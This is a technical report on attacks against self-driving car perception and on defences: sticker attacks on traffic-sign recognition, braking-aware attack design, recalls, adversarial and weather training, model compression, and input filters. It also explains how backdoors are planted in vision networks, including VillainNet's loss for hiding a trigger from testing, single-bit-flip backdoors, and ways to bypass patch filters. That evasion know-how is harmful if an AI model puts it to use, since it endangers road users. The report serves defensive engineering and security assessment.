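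### Attacks on four production cars

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't say which models they used, but chose them from these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gives five combinations of car and sign.

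The team attacked each pair with three published sticker designs (RP2, SIB and FTE). They generated each design once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, as an attacker without access to the car's own model would have to. The team drove each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

Only two combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. That is two of the six attacks tested on that car's stop-sign recognition, so the low overall average should not reassure its manufacturer. None of the 18 speed-limit combinations worked.

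The tests have several limits. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, so the tests did not measure whether a car would have braked. The team drove at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. With only three runs per test, an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three in about 6% of tests. The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including a brand the team did not test and models that may use different systems.

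### Cars that remember signs

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. To test this, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. These three cars responded as if the sign were still there in every trial. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

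With this kind of memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign on each approach. If a hiding attack has a 0.9 probability of success at each chance, it hides the sign throughout 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. If a false-sign attack has a 0.05 probability of success at each chance, it succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of approaches.

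Consecutive real frames are correlated because they show nearly the same scene in the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If a single factor, such as the angle of the sun, decided all 20 chances together, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of approaches and the false sign would appear in 5%. If the chances came in five independent groups of four, the figures would be 59% and 23%. Correlation therefore makes it easier to hide a sign but harder to invent one. Distance also matters, because if the hiding attack always fails at close range, the car will memorise the sign there, however well the attack worked further away.

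The team's own metrics allow for distance and speed. SysHA estimates the success of a hiding attack and SysAA that of an appearing attack, one that creates a false sign:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / (n·v·t))

Here d is the distance from which the model detects an untampered sign, divided into n equal stretches, and fᵢ is the attack's per-frame success rate in stretch i. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The car therefore has d/(v·t) chances to memorise the sign, and the exponent is the number of chances per stretch.

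The result depends heavily on t, which outsiders don't know; the tests show only that one second is long enough. For example, suppose a car at 30 mph can detect a sign from 30 m, and a hiding attack has a per-frame success rate of 90% at every distance. If memorising takes half a second, the car has about 4.5 chances and SysHA is 62%, but if it takes a twentieth of a second, the car has about 45 chances and SysHA is below 1%. The team averages the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The metrics also multiply the success rates as if the chances were independent, so correlation affects them in the same way as it affects the 12% and 64% figures.

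For an attacker with full access to the model, RP2's average success rate falls from 56.8% per frame to a SysHA of 6.6%, and FTE's falls from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's falls less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's designers also proposed an appearing attack, which has only about a third of the hiding attack's per-frame success rate but a SysAA of 87.6%. A defence against hiding attacks thus needs to recover the sign only once on each approach, while a defence against false signs has to work every time. The memory would presumably keep an accidental false detection just as long.

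Memory can't fully explain why so few attacks worked on the production cars. The car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. Covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but about three at 35 mph, so the cars had roughly seven times as many chances to memorise each sign as they would on a city street.

### Attacks designed around braking distance

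Wang and colleagues describe their 2023 study as the first to measure how object-hiding attacks affect a whole driving system. After finding that published stop-sign attacks never made their simulated car cross the stop line, they designed SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to the way a car approaches a sign.

A sign looks small for most of the car's approach and grows quickly at the end. Its width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which it has a given width is proportional to 1/s². For example, the camera records four times as many frames of a sign 50 pixels wide as of one 100 pixels wide. Earlier designers optimised their patterns for all sign sizes equally, whereas SysAdv weights each size by how often it appears. It also leaves out distances from which the car can no longer stop and those from which the detector would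 miss even an untampered sign. Either change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, far less than the two together.

Small changes in per-frame success can produce large changes in how a car drives. SysAdv raised the overall per-frame success rate of the attack on YOLOv5 from 41.0% to 62.3%. At 35 mph, the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from 0% to 100%. A slower car can detect the sign later and still stop, so at 25 mph the same pattern caused no violations and a modified version caused them in one run out of ten.

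How hard the car can brake also affects whether an attack succeeds. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² and about 36 m at a gentler 3.4 m/s². If it first detects the sign at 40 m, it has 1.3 seconds to spare with hard braking but only 0.3 seconds with gentle braking. In the simulations, the original attack on YOLOv5 never caused a violation under hard braking with any of the three tracker settings tested. Under gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings from Baidu's Apollo and in 50% with those from Autoware, an open-source driving system. SysAdv caused violations in about 98% of runs on average across all the settings. Allowing harder braking in an emergency may therefore be a low-cost defence against weaker attacks, but it will not stop an attack designed to account for braking distance.

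The finding that older attacks have no effect on the vehicle applies only to stop signs. The team also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, adding it digitally to real video. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average without SysAdv and about 82% with it. At 35 mph, the unmodified pattern caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector.

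SysAdv also shows a limit of SysHA. Its pattern for YOLOv5 never hides the sign between 5 and 10 m, so SysHA is 0%. A car with sign memory would eventually display the sign, but at 35 mph it would be too late to stop before the line. Applying the SysHA formula only to distances beyond 20 m, with t set to half a second, gives 96%, much closer to the 100% violation rate in the simulation. To predict braking, an engineer should therefore leave out detections that come too late for the car to stop.

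SysAdv was not among the attacks on production cars, because nobody had shown that its patterns transfer to a model they were not designed for. It is still useful for testing defences, and Wu and colleagues used it to test AdROD.

### Other tests of vehicle behaviour

Evidence on false signs is mixed. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a false stop sign made with DiffSign stopped the vehicle in every trial, while earlier designs, including SIB, never did. In another study, SIB's false sign had scored 64% on SysAA, even against models it was not designed for. The two studies used different conditions, but the gap suggests that a high SysAA does not guarantee that a vehicle will brake.

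Attacks on steering can leave a driver less time to react than attacks on signs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

A test in a full-size car does not necessarily show how an attack affects driving. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran path-prediction models in an Audi Q8 and altered the data those models received about the car and nearby traffic. This moved the predicted end point by up to about 8 m. But the predictions never controlled the car, so later images could not correct the error. An attacker would also need access to the car's internal data.

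Most of the 21 papers in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested attacks in simulators and assumed full knowledge of the model. Only four assumed no such knowledge, and three of those described attacks that needed little equipment. One attack used three white dots on the road to lead cars into the opposite lane, another used painted lines at turns, and the third projected images of people or signs onto the road and other surfaces. These three attacks are easier to carry out than one whose pattern requires a copy of the manufacturer's network.

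### What recalls and investigations show

Natural failures have a longer public record. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. According to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026), Waymo updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but similar incidents continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update.

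The update may still have lowered the rate of incidents per mile, since almost a year of driving followed it and the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026).

A second Waymo recall, in spring 2026, covered 3,791 vehicles that might drive into floodwater. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) describes two incidents in San Antonio that April. In one, a creek swept away an empty robotaxi. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. A filter that cleans camera images would not help there, because the error came after detection. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where its cars drive in bad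 weather, which adds almost no computing load but takes cars out of service.

NHTSA lists nine low-visibility Tesla crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. There may have been more, because Jalopnik reports that NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's crash data could have led to under-reporting.

Unnecessary braking has a milder safety record. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests missed objects deserve more of the budget than phantom ones. However, an attacker could trigger braking when a lorry is close behind, so the record of accidental braking may understate the danger of deliberate attacks.

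Incident counts do not give the risk per mile. Waymo says its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). The figure is the company's own, and a good average can hide a repeated failure in one situation, such as passing stopped school buses.

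None of these cases involves a confirmed malicious adversarial attack on a production vehicle, and the attacks in the literature discussed here were researchers' experiments. This is only weak evidence that nobody has attempted such an attack, because a missed detection caused by a sticker on a sign could look like an ordinary one in the car's data, and the sticker might be gone before anyone inspected the sign.

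### Natural failures or attackers first?

The case for spending first on natural failures is that every car encounters glare, rain and unusual scenes, and these failures have already led to a death and several recalls. An attacker has to find a pattern that works on the target car, put it in the right place and leave it there long enough. On the four production cars, 28 of 30 attempts to do this with published designs failed. Better detection in fog also helps customers in everyday driving, while a car with a patch filter may never encounter a patch.

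The case for preparing for attackers is that past frequency is a poor predictor of a threat that someone can choose to create. An attacker, unlike bad weather, can look for a neural network's weakest point, and cars with the same software share the same weakness. Suppose 100 cars of a vulnerable model pass a junction every day, and a sticker makes half of them miss the stop sign. The sticker causes 50 violations a day until somebody removes it, and anyone with the file can print another. The manufacturer might need months to retrain and test the neural network, and can't easily add a sensor to cars it has already sold.

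The disagreement over how likely attacks are matters less for defences that also help against natural failures. Sign memory, harder emergency braking and a timely warning to the driver all reduce the harm from a missed detection, whether fog or a sticker caused it, so engineers can add these first. The choice is difficult for defences such as patch filters, which use computing time on every image and may not help with natural failures.

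### A ranking for one kind of car

The table below ranks the threats in one reasonable order for a camera-based Level 2 car. Exposure is how often the car meets the threat, and severity is the likely harm if nothing corrects the error. The more effort a deliberate attack takes, the lower its expected exposure. The last column gives the time left for the driver or the car to react.

| Rank | Threat | Exposure | Severity | Attacker effort | Time to react |
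|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glare, fog or dust hides a vehicle or pedestrian | Frequent | High | None needed | Often too short after a late warning |
| 2 | The car misjudges an unusual scene, such as a flood | Occasional | High | None needed | Varies, longer for an attentive driver |
| 3 | Marks on the road steer the car out of its lane | No confirmed attack | High | Low to high, depending on the design | Can be shorter than a driver's reaction |
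| 4 | A sticker hides a stop sign | No confirmed attack | High at a busy junction | High for most cars tested | Shorter at higher speeds |
| 5 | A clothing pattern hides a pedestrian | No confirmed attack | Very high | High | Short |
| 6 | A false sign or object makes the car brake | No confirmed attack | Usually low | Low with a projector | Short for traffic behind |

Adding up scores for the four criteria would hide important differences, as it did in the Lancaster ratings of defences. The hidden pedestrian has the worst outcome but ranks fifth, because few attackers would accept the danger to the person wearing the pattern. Marks on the road rank above stop-sign stickers because some designs need no access to the model and leave the driver almost no time to react. A manufacturer with evidence that its lane-centring system ignores such marks could reasonably rank the stickers higher.

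The order also changes with the vehicle. In a Level 4 taxi, nobody is watching the road, so an unusual scene becomes at least as serious as poor visibility. False objects also rank higher, because no driver can override the braking and an attacker could use them to block a street. For a car that drives only at parking speeds, the stop-sign attack ranks last, since the car can stop within a metre or two of detecting the sign.

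The attacker effort column is the most likely to change without warning. If someone published a sticker design that reliably hid stop signs from a popular production car, other attackers would only need to print it, and the manufacturer would have to move that threat to the top of the list for every car running the same software.

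## Hardening the model before it ships

A manufacturer that learns of a sticker design that fools its detector can retrain the detector on images of such stickers without making it slower in the car. Training on simulated bad weather does not slow the detector either, and using a smaller network frees computing time for other defences. But someone with access to the training process can also change the model in ways that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

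### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the detector's errors low even when an attacker makes the most damaging change within set limits. As a formula:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + M ⊙ δ), y) ], with |δ| ≤ β at every pixel

Here x is a training image, y is the correct list of boxes and labels, f_θ is the detector with weights θ, and δ is the attacker's change to the pixels. The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it pixel by pixel (⊙) confines the change to the patch, and β limits how much any pixel can change. The loss L measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer. The inner max is the largest loss that any allowed patch can cause. The outer min is over the weights, so training aims to minimise the average (E) of this worst-case loss over the training images.

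Finding the true maximum for every image would take too long, so training programs approximate it in small steps. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu et al., 2025) describes an efficient way to do this for detectors.

Suppose a training image contains a stop sign in a box 100 pixels square. Half the time, the program leaves the sign unpatched so that the detector also learns from clean objects. Otherwise, it marks out a patch 40 pixels square at a random position near the centre of the box, because the detector could learn to locate the sign from a patch in a fixed position. The program then runs the detector on the image, calculates the loss, and works backwards through the network to find how strongly each pixel and each weight affects the loss.

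The program divides the patch into 64 small squares and selects the 32 whose pixels affect the loss most. It shifts those pixels by 8/255 of the brightness range in whichever direction raises the loss, and adds a much fainter pattern, of at most 4/255, across the whole image. It uses the same backward pass to adjust the detector's weights to lower the loss. It repeats this eight times, so the patch gets stronger, up to a limit of 64/255, while the detector adapts to it. Because each backward pass improves both the patch and the detector, Li and colleagues say the method needs close to the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

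### How far the protection carries

A detector trained on one kind of patch may stay vulnerable to others. Wu and colleagues trained YOLO-small on patched stop signs and tested it on both patched stop signs and other patched objects. The table gives attack success rates per image, where an attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places the box badly.

| Patched object | Undefended detector | Trained on stop-sign patches |
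|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (four designs) | 0.38–0.85 | 0.09–0.19 |
| Traffic light (two designs) | 0.44–0.73 | 0.23–0.48 |
| Car (two designs) | 0.87–0.91 | 0.50–0.61 |
| Person (two designs) | 0.59–0.69 | 0.65–0.68 |

Training on stop signs helped partly with traffic lights and cars but not with people. After training, one of the two patches on people worked on about 25 more of the 426 images, which may be chance. The protection also depended on the type of pattern. Against faint, semi-transparent overlays on stop signs, the retrained detector did worse than AdROD, which trains without attacked images.

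The drop in mAP on clean images, from 0.562 to 0.539, came mainly from false detections. The share of the detector's boxes that were correct fell from 66.6% to 63.4%, while the share of real objects it found fell only from 51.5% to 50.3%. In a car, extra false boxes could cause more unnecessary braking.

Even the good results on stop signs may be too favourable, because the team designed these patches to fool the undefended detector, not the retrained one.

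Li and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on patched objects from 80 classes, then designed new attacks against it. They tried to hide people with a printed patch or with clothing covered in one of two adversarial patterns, neither of which had appeared in training. The table gives the average precision for people, which is mAP for a single class.

| Training method | Patch | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
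|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.373 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Patches only | 0.354 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Faint whole-image noise only | 0.561 | 0.305 | 0.396 |
| PBCAT (selected patch areas plus noise) | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against patches. Adding the faint noise accounted for most of the improvement against patches, while choosing the most sensitive parts of each patch mattered more against clothing. Accuracy on clean photographs of people fell from 0.962 to 0.954. In four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing, the PBCAT detector found the people in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them.

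These results are the better guide to what adversarial training can achieve, but they don't show how well it would protect a car. The team didn't test YOLO or report separate results for road signs. Under attack from small patches designed for it, the trained detector had an mAP of 0.378 across all 80 classes, compared with 0.317 after training on noise alone. The gain also varies with the detector. On FCOS, a faster single-stage design, PBCAT raised average precision against the patch only from 0.539 to 0.580, and training on noise alone lowered it to 0.299. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat the experiment on its own detector, with patches on every class that affects braking or steering.

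Much of the development work is making enough different adversarial patches, and *IPG* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to generate them for training. The final test should also combine patches with poor image quality, because a patched sign can appear in rain or in a noisy night-time image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) does this by adding several kinds of noise to patched images.

### Training on bad weather and sensor faults

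Corruption training deals with accidental failures. A program adds an effect such as rain, motion blur or sensor noise to a clean training image and keeps the original label. The detector or driving model then learns to give the same answer for both versions. If an effect hides an object completely, the program should delete that object's label, or the detector will learn to report objects that the image does not show.

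Simple effects also exist for lidar. Fog absorbs more of the laser's light over longer distances, so a program can keep each point with a probability of

P(d) = e^(−αd)

where d is the distance in metres and α sets the density of the fog. With α at 0.02, about 67% of points survive at 20 m and 37% at 50 m.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested corruption training on a full-size Volkswagen. Their model was a small end-to-end network that steers from camera images. For each of the 292,000 images in the original training set, they added a copy with a randomly chosen effect and strength. They then fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on the enlarged set. The original and fine-tuned models each drove the same 450 m street three times in normal conditions and three times in each of four difficult ones.

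| Condition | Runs completed by original model | Runs completed by fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the difficult conditions, the fine-tuned model completed all 12 runs, while the original model completed only one. In glare, the original model ended every run in a collision, twice within the first 14% of the route. In normal conditions, fine-tuning reduced the car's average deviation from the reference path by about 14% and made its steering smoother.

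The gap is too large to be luck, but the study trained and tested one small model on a single street. It also compared only two versions of that model, so some of the improvement could have come from extra training rather than from the added effects. Repeating the experiment with a third version, fine-tuned for just as long on clean images, would show whether it did.

The simulated effects did not have to look realistic to help. None of them copied the reflections of a wet road, yet the fine-tuned model completed every wet-road run. The camera effects took about 24 ms per image on average on the test car's computer, so making 292,000 altered images would take about two hours. Corruption training is a sensible first use of a development budget because poor visibility ranks first among the threats to a camera-based Level 2 car, and this training showed no loss in normal driving.

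### Smaller models must pass the tests again

Engineers usually compress a network before it goes into a car, mostly by quantisation, pruning or distillation. Compression can free up time for a runtime defence. If it halved the detector's time on the Jetson Xavier, eight cameras would need 60 ms instead of 120 ms. That would leave 40 ms of a 100 ms cycle, which is enough for gradient smoothing on every camera at 1.5 ms each, but not for Segment-and-Complete on even one.

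Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. With 8 bits and a range from −1 to 1, a weight can take 256 values about 0.0078 apart, so 0.3127 becomes 0.3137. YOLO-small has about 7 million weights, which take up 29 MB at 32 bits each and 7 MB at 8 bits. Many chips also calculate faster with 8-bit numbers.

The rounding errors are tiny, but they add up across layers and matter most for objects the detector barely recognises. Suppose rounding lowers every score by 0.02 and the confidence threshold is 0.25. A clean stop sign that drops from 0.92 to 0.90 is still detected, while a patched one that drops from 0.26 to 0.24 is missed. The mAP on clean images would hardly change, but the attack success rate would rise. Rounding can also raise scores, so the only way to know its effect on a particular model is to test it.

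Quantisation can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks work by calculating which small pixel changes would lower the model's score, and rounding can hide the effect of those changes. The attack then fails in the test, although a patch designed on the 32-bit version might still fool the 8-bit one. An assessor should therefore design patches on the 32-bit version and test them on the 8-bit one.

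Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Setting scattered weights to zero saves time only on hardware that can skip them, but removing whole channels gives a smaller network that runs faster on any chip. Engineers usually train the pruned network a little longer to recover lost accuracy. If they use only clean images, they may undo some of the adversarial training.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. A common loss is

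L = CE(y, student) + w · KL(teacher, student)

where CE (cross-entropy) measures how far the student's output is from the correct label y, KL measures how far it is from the teacher's output, and w sets the balance between the two. The student copies the teacher only on the images used in training. A teacher that resists patches may not pass this on unless those images include patched ones.

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) shows that a compressed model can't be judged by its accuracy on clean images alone. The team worked with SuperNets, large networks that contain many smaller ones with shared weights. Training a SuperNet involves distillation, and choosing a smaller network inside it works much like pruning. On a set of German traffic signs, the smallest network did 72% less computation than the largest, yet both labelled about 94% to 96% of clean images correctly.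 But when the team planted a hidden fault in the largest network, an attack succeeded on 81% of images in that network and only 3% in the smallest. The team created this difference deliberately, so it isn't evidence of what compression does by itself, but it shows that test results for one size of a model may not hold for another.

### Hidden triggers

The fault in that experiment was a backdoor, a response that an attacker trains into the model and later sets off with a trigger. *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration, used a mark the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign as the trigger. The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the trigger in advance instead of having to find a weakness the model already has, as a designer of adversarial patches must.

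VillainNet hides the backdoor in only part of a SuperNet. A car might use one of these to switch between a slow, accurate network in a storm and a fast one in clear weather. An ordinary backdoor spreads through the shared weights to every network inside, so testing any one of them can reveal it. To prevent this, the attacker trains the target network to give the wrong label on images with the trigger, and trains other networks to give the right label on the same images. The loss is

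L = d · CE(correct label, other network) + p · CE(attacker's label, target network)

where d, from 0 to 1, measures how much the other network differs from the target, and p sets the strength of the backdoor. A network similar to the target has a small d, so the training does little to remove the backdoor from it. The attacker can thereby affect a whole group of similar networks, such as those that the car uses in storms.

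The backdoor worked on 75% to 99.9% of triggered images, depending on the target, and on about 99% in many cases. Oygenblik and colleagues calculate that a defender who tests networks at random would need 66 attempts on average to find an affected one, and 250 in the hardest case. In an ordinarily poisoned SuperNet, testing one network would be enough, so they estimate that detecting this backdoor takes about 66 times as much computation.

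Checking could take more work in practice. In the hardest case, four in every 1,000 networks were detectable, so a defender would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of testing at least one of them. The calculation also counts a network as detectable if its attack success rate is unusually high, but defenders can measure that rate only if they have the trigger. In one experiment, 66 of 1,000 networks counted as detectable although the backdoor worked on at most 8.5% of images in any of them. A real inspection would probably miss such a weak effect.

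A manufacturer can avoid most of this search by limiting which networks the car may use. A SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ networks, but a car could work with five. Testing those five thoroughly and blocking the rest costs five times as much as testing one.

Oygenblik reports in *villainnet presented at ccs 25* that the attack has passed a reproducibility check, but only on image classifiers. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* claims that the attack gives attackers control of the vehicle, but the experiments did not involve a vehicle, and a misread sign would still have to get past the tracker and planner to affect the driving.

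Inspecting images for suspicious marks won't find every trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* uses the movements of nearby vehicles to set off a backdoor in an end-to-end driving model. Driving tests can miss backdoors too. In *BADControl*, a backdoor in an adaptive cruise control system produced a 100% crash rate, but an advanced tool for finding dangerous driving situations found only one crash. That system used a conventional controller rather than a deep network, but in either case a tester is unlikely to recreate an unknown trigger by chance.

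### Controls on data, suppliers and model files

Oygenblik and colleagues list three ways for an attacker to plant a backdoor: through a pretrained model that companies share, an employee, or malware on the training servers. Sharing is common because training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 GPU hours. Controls on all three cost little compared with retraining and add almost no computing load in the car.

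The manufacturer should record where each training file came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. A second person can then check a random sample of labels, with extra attention to stop signs, traffic lights and pedestrians. The sample size depends on how much poisoned data the manufacturer is willing to miss. If 10% of images carry a trigger and a wrong label, as in the VillainNet experiments, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. This check won't catch attacks that poison images without changing their labels.

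To reduce the risk from employees and malware, the manufacturer can require two people to approve any change to the training data or code. It can also keep a protected copy of both, so that an independent team can retrain the model and compare the results.

A supplier should provide the same records for its own data, along with the training code and the history of any pretrained model it started from. If the supplier refuses to share them, the manufacturer should at least have the right to test the model and receive an uncompressed copy. Fine-tuning a supplier's model on clean data may weaken a backdoor but is not guaranteed to remove it.

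The manufacturer then has to make sure the car runs the model that was tested, and can do so with a digital signature. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the car recalculates the hash, checks the signature against it with the matching public key, and rejects the file if the check fails.

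The manufacturer should sign the model last, after compression and testing. The signature should also cover the confidence thresholds, the image-processing settings and the list of permitted networks, because raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 would hide most stop signs without changing any weights. The car should reject old versions, or an attacker could reinstall a correctly signed model with a known weakness. A signature can't show that the model was free of backdoors when it was signed.

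A check at loading also does not protect the model while it runs. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how an attacker who has broken into the computer could replace a narrow part of the network, often one neuron or channel per layer, with a backdoor. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* reports that researchers at George Mason University planted a backdoor by flipping a single bit of a model's weights. They used Rowhammer, which reads memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change.

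Memory that corrects single-bit errors makes bit-flip attacks harder. Quantisation also limits the damage from one flip. In a 32-bit weight, a flipped bit can turn a small number into an enormous one, but in an 8-bit weight it can shift the value by at most about half the range.

The car can also recalculate the hash of the weights in memory at regular intervals and reload the signed file if the hash has changed. This takes little computing for a 7 MB detector. If the check runs every second, a car moving at 40 km/h would travel at most about 11 m before the change is detected.

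## Filtering each camera frame

Adversarial training protects best against patches similar to those used in training. An input filter changes the image instead of the network, so the same filter can work with different detectors, and a manufacturer can add it in a software update. But the filter adds processing time to every image and can damage images that nobody has attacked.

### Finding a patch and neutralising it

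Most filters divide the image into small windows, rate how unusual each one looks, and mark those that score above a threshold. They then blur, black out or repaint the marked areas and pass the result to the detector.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) introduced a filter that detects sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Suppose four pixels in a row of sky have brightness values of 120, 122, 121 and 123 on a scale from 0 to 255. The average difference between neighbours is 1.7. Four pixels in a noisy patch might have values of 20, 240, 35 and 220, with an average difference of 203. With a threshold of 50, the filter marks the patch and reduces its contrast.

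Real signs also have sharp edges. The values across the edge of a white letter on a stop sign might be 60, 60, 230 and 230, an average step of 57, so the same threshold would mark the lettering. A threshold of 100 would leave the lettering unmarked but would miss a patch with gentler shading, such as 40, 90, 140 and 190.

Jedi uses entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a window are:

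H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of pixels with value v. A window split equally between two shades has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split equally among all 256 shades has 8 bits. Adversarial patches tend to have high entropy, so Jedi locates and removes high-entropy regions. Foliage and gravel can also have high entropy.

Segment-and-Complete uses a small neural network to outline the patch, completes the outline if the network finds only part of the patch, and removes the area inside. The network learns from example patches, so it may miss a patch with an unfamiliar shape or texture.

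JPEG compression processes the whole image instead of searching for a patch. It splits the image into small blocks, represents each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and discards much of the fine detail. This can remove faint noise but leaves bold shapes largely intact.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which should also remove the adversarial pattern. This is too slow for a moving car. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2024), adversarial patches lowered the detector's average confidence by 22.06%. Segment-and-Complete restored 3.45%, while a diffusion model restored 26.61%, which took confidence above its original level. Higher confidence does not prove that the detections are right, and a network that fills in plausible scenery could cover a real object.

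### Five defences against ten patches

Wu and colleagues tested four of these methods and the masking defence ObjectSeeker on the same YOLO-small detector. The table shows attack success rates per image, and the last row shows the mAP on clean images.

| Patched object (attack) | No defence | JPEG | Gradient smoothing | Segment-and-Complete | Jedi | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (RP2) | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.490 | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.602 |
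| Stop sign (FTE) | 0.851 | 0.808 | 0.644 | 0.851 | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| Stop sign (SysAdv) | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.521 | 0.728 | 0.655 | 0.651 |
| Stop sign (smooth SysAdv) | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.414 | 0.375 | 0.483 | 0.287 |
| Person (rectangle) | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.587 | 0.524 |
| Person (square) | 0.587 | 0.567 | 0.298 | 0.124 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Traffic light (flush) | 0.443 | 0.424 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
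| Traffic light (wide) | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.351 | 0.131 | 0.547 | 0.512 |
| Car (fixed position) | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.882 | 0.913 |
| Car (free position) | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.534 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Clean mAP | 0.562 | 0.537 | 0.472 | 0.558 | – | 0.557 |

Gradient smoothing and Segment-and-Complete both cut the average success rate of the ten attacks from 0.69 to 0.48. Segment-and-Complete cut the success rate of one square patch on people from 0.587 to 0.124, but left the rates for all four stop-sign patches unchanged to three decimal places. It was built mainly for square patches with noisy textures, and it probably didn't detect the stop-sign designs as patches. Gradient smoothing reduced the success rate of nine of the ten attacks, but it also lowered mAP on clean images from 0.562 to 0.472, a drop about four times as large as that from adversarial training on stop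 signs.

The smooth version of SysAdv has few sharp edges, and both gradient smoothing and Jedi made it more successful than it was with no filter. The filters may have missed the patch while damaging the rest of the sign. An attacker facing either filter would still do better with the ordinary SysAdv patch, which succeeded in 52.1% of images against smoothing and 65.5% against Jedi. Removing the sharp texture had roughly halved the patch's strength.

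None of these attacks was adaptive, so the results favour the filters. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also tested attacks designed around each defence. Segment-and-Complete was easy to bypass. An attacker could also get past gradient smoothing by optimising the patch to be smooth, although *Local Gradients Smoothing* had reported unusually strong resistance to one kind of adaptive attack. Jedi held up better because lowering a patch's entropy to avoid detection also weakens the attack.

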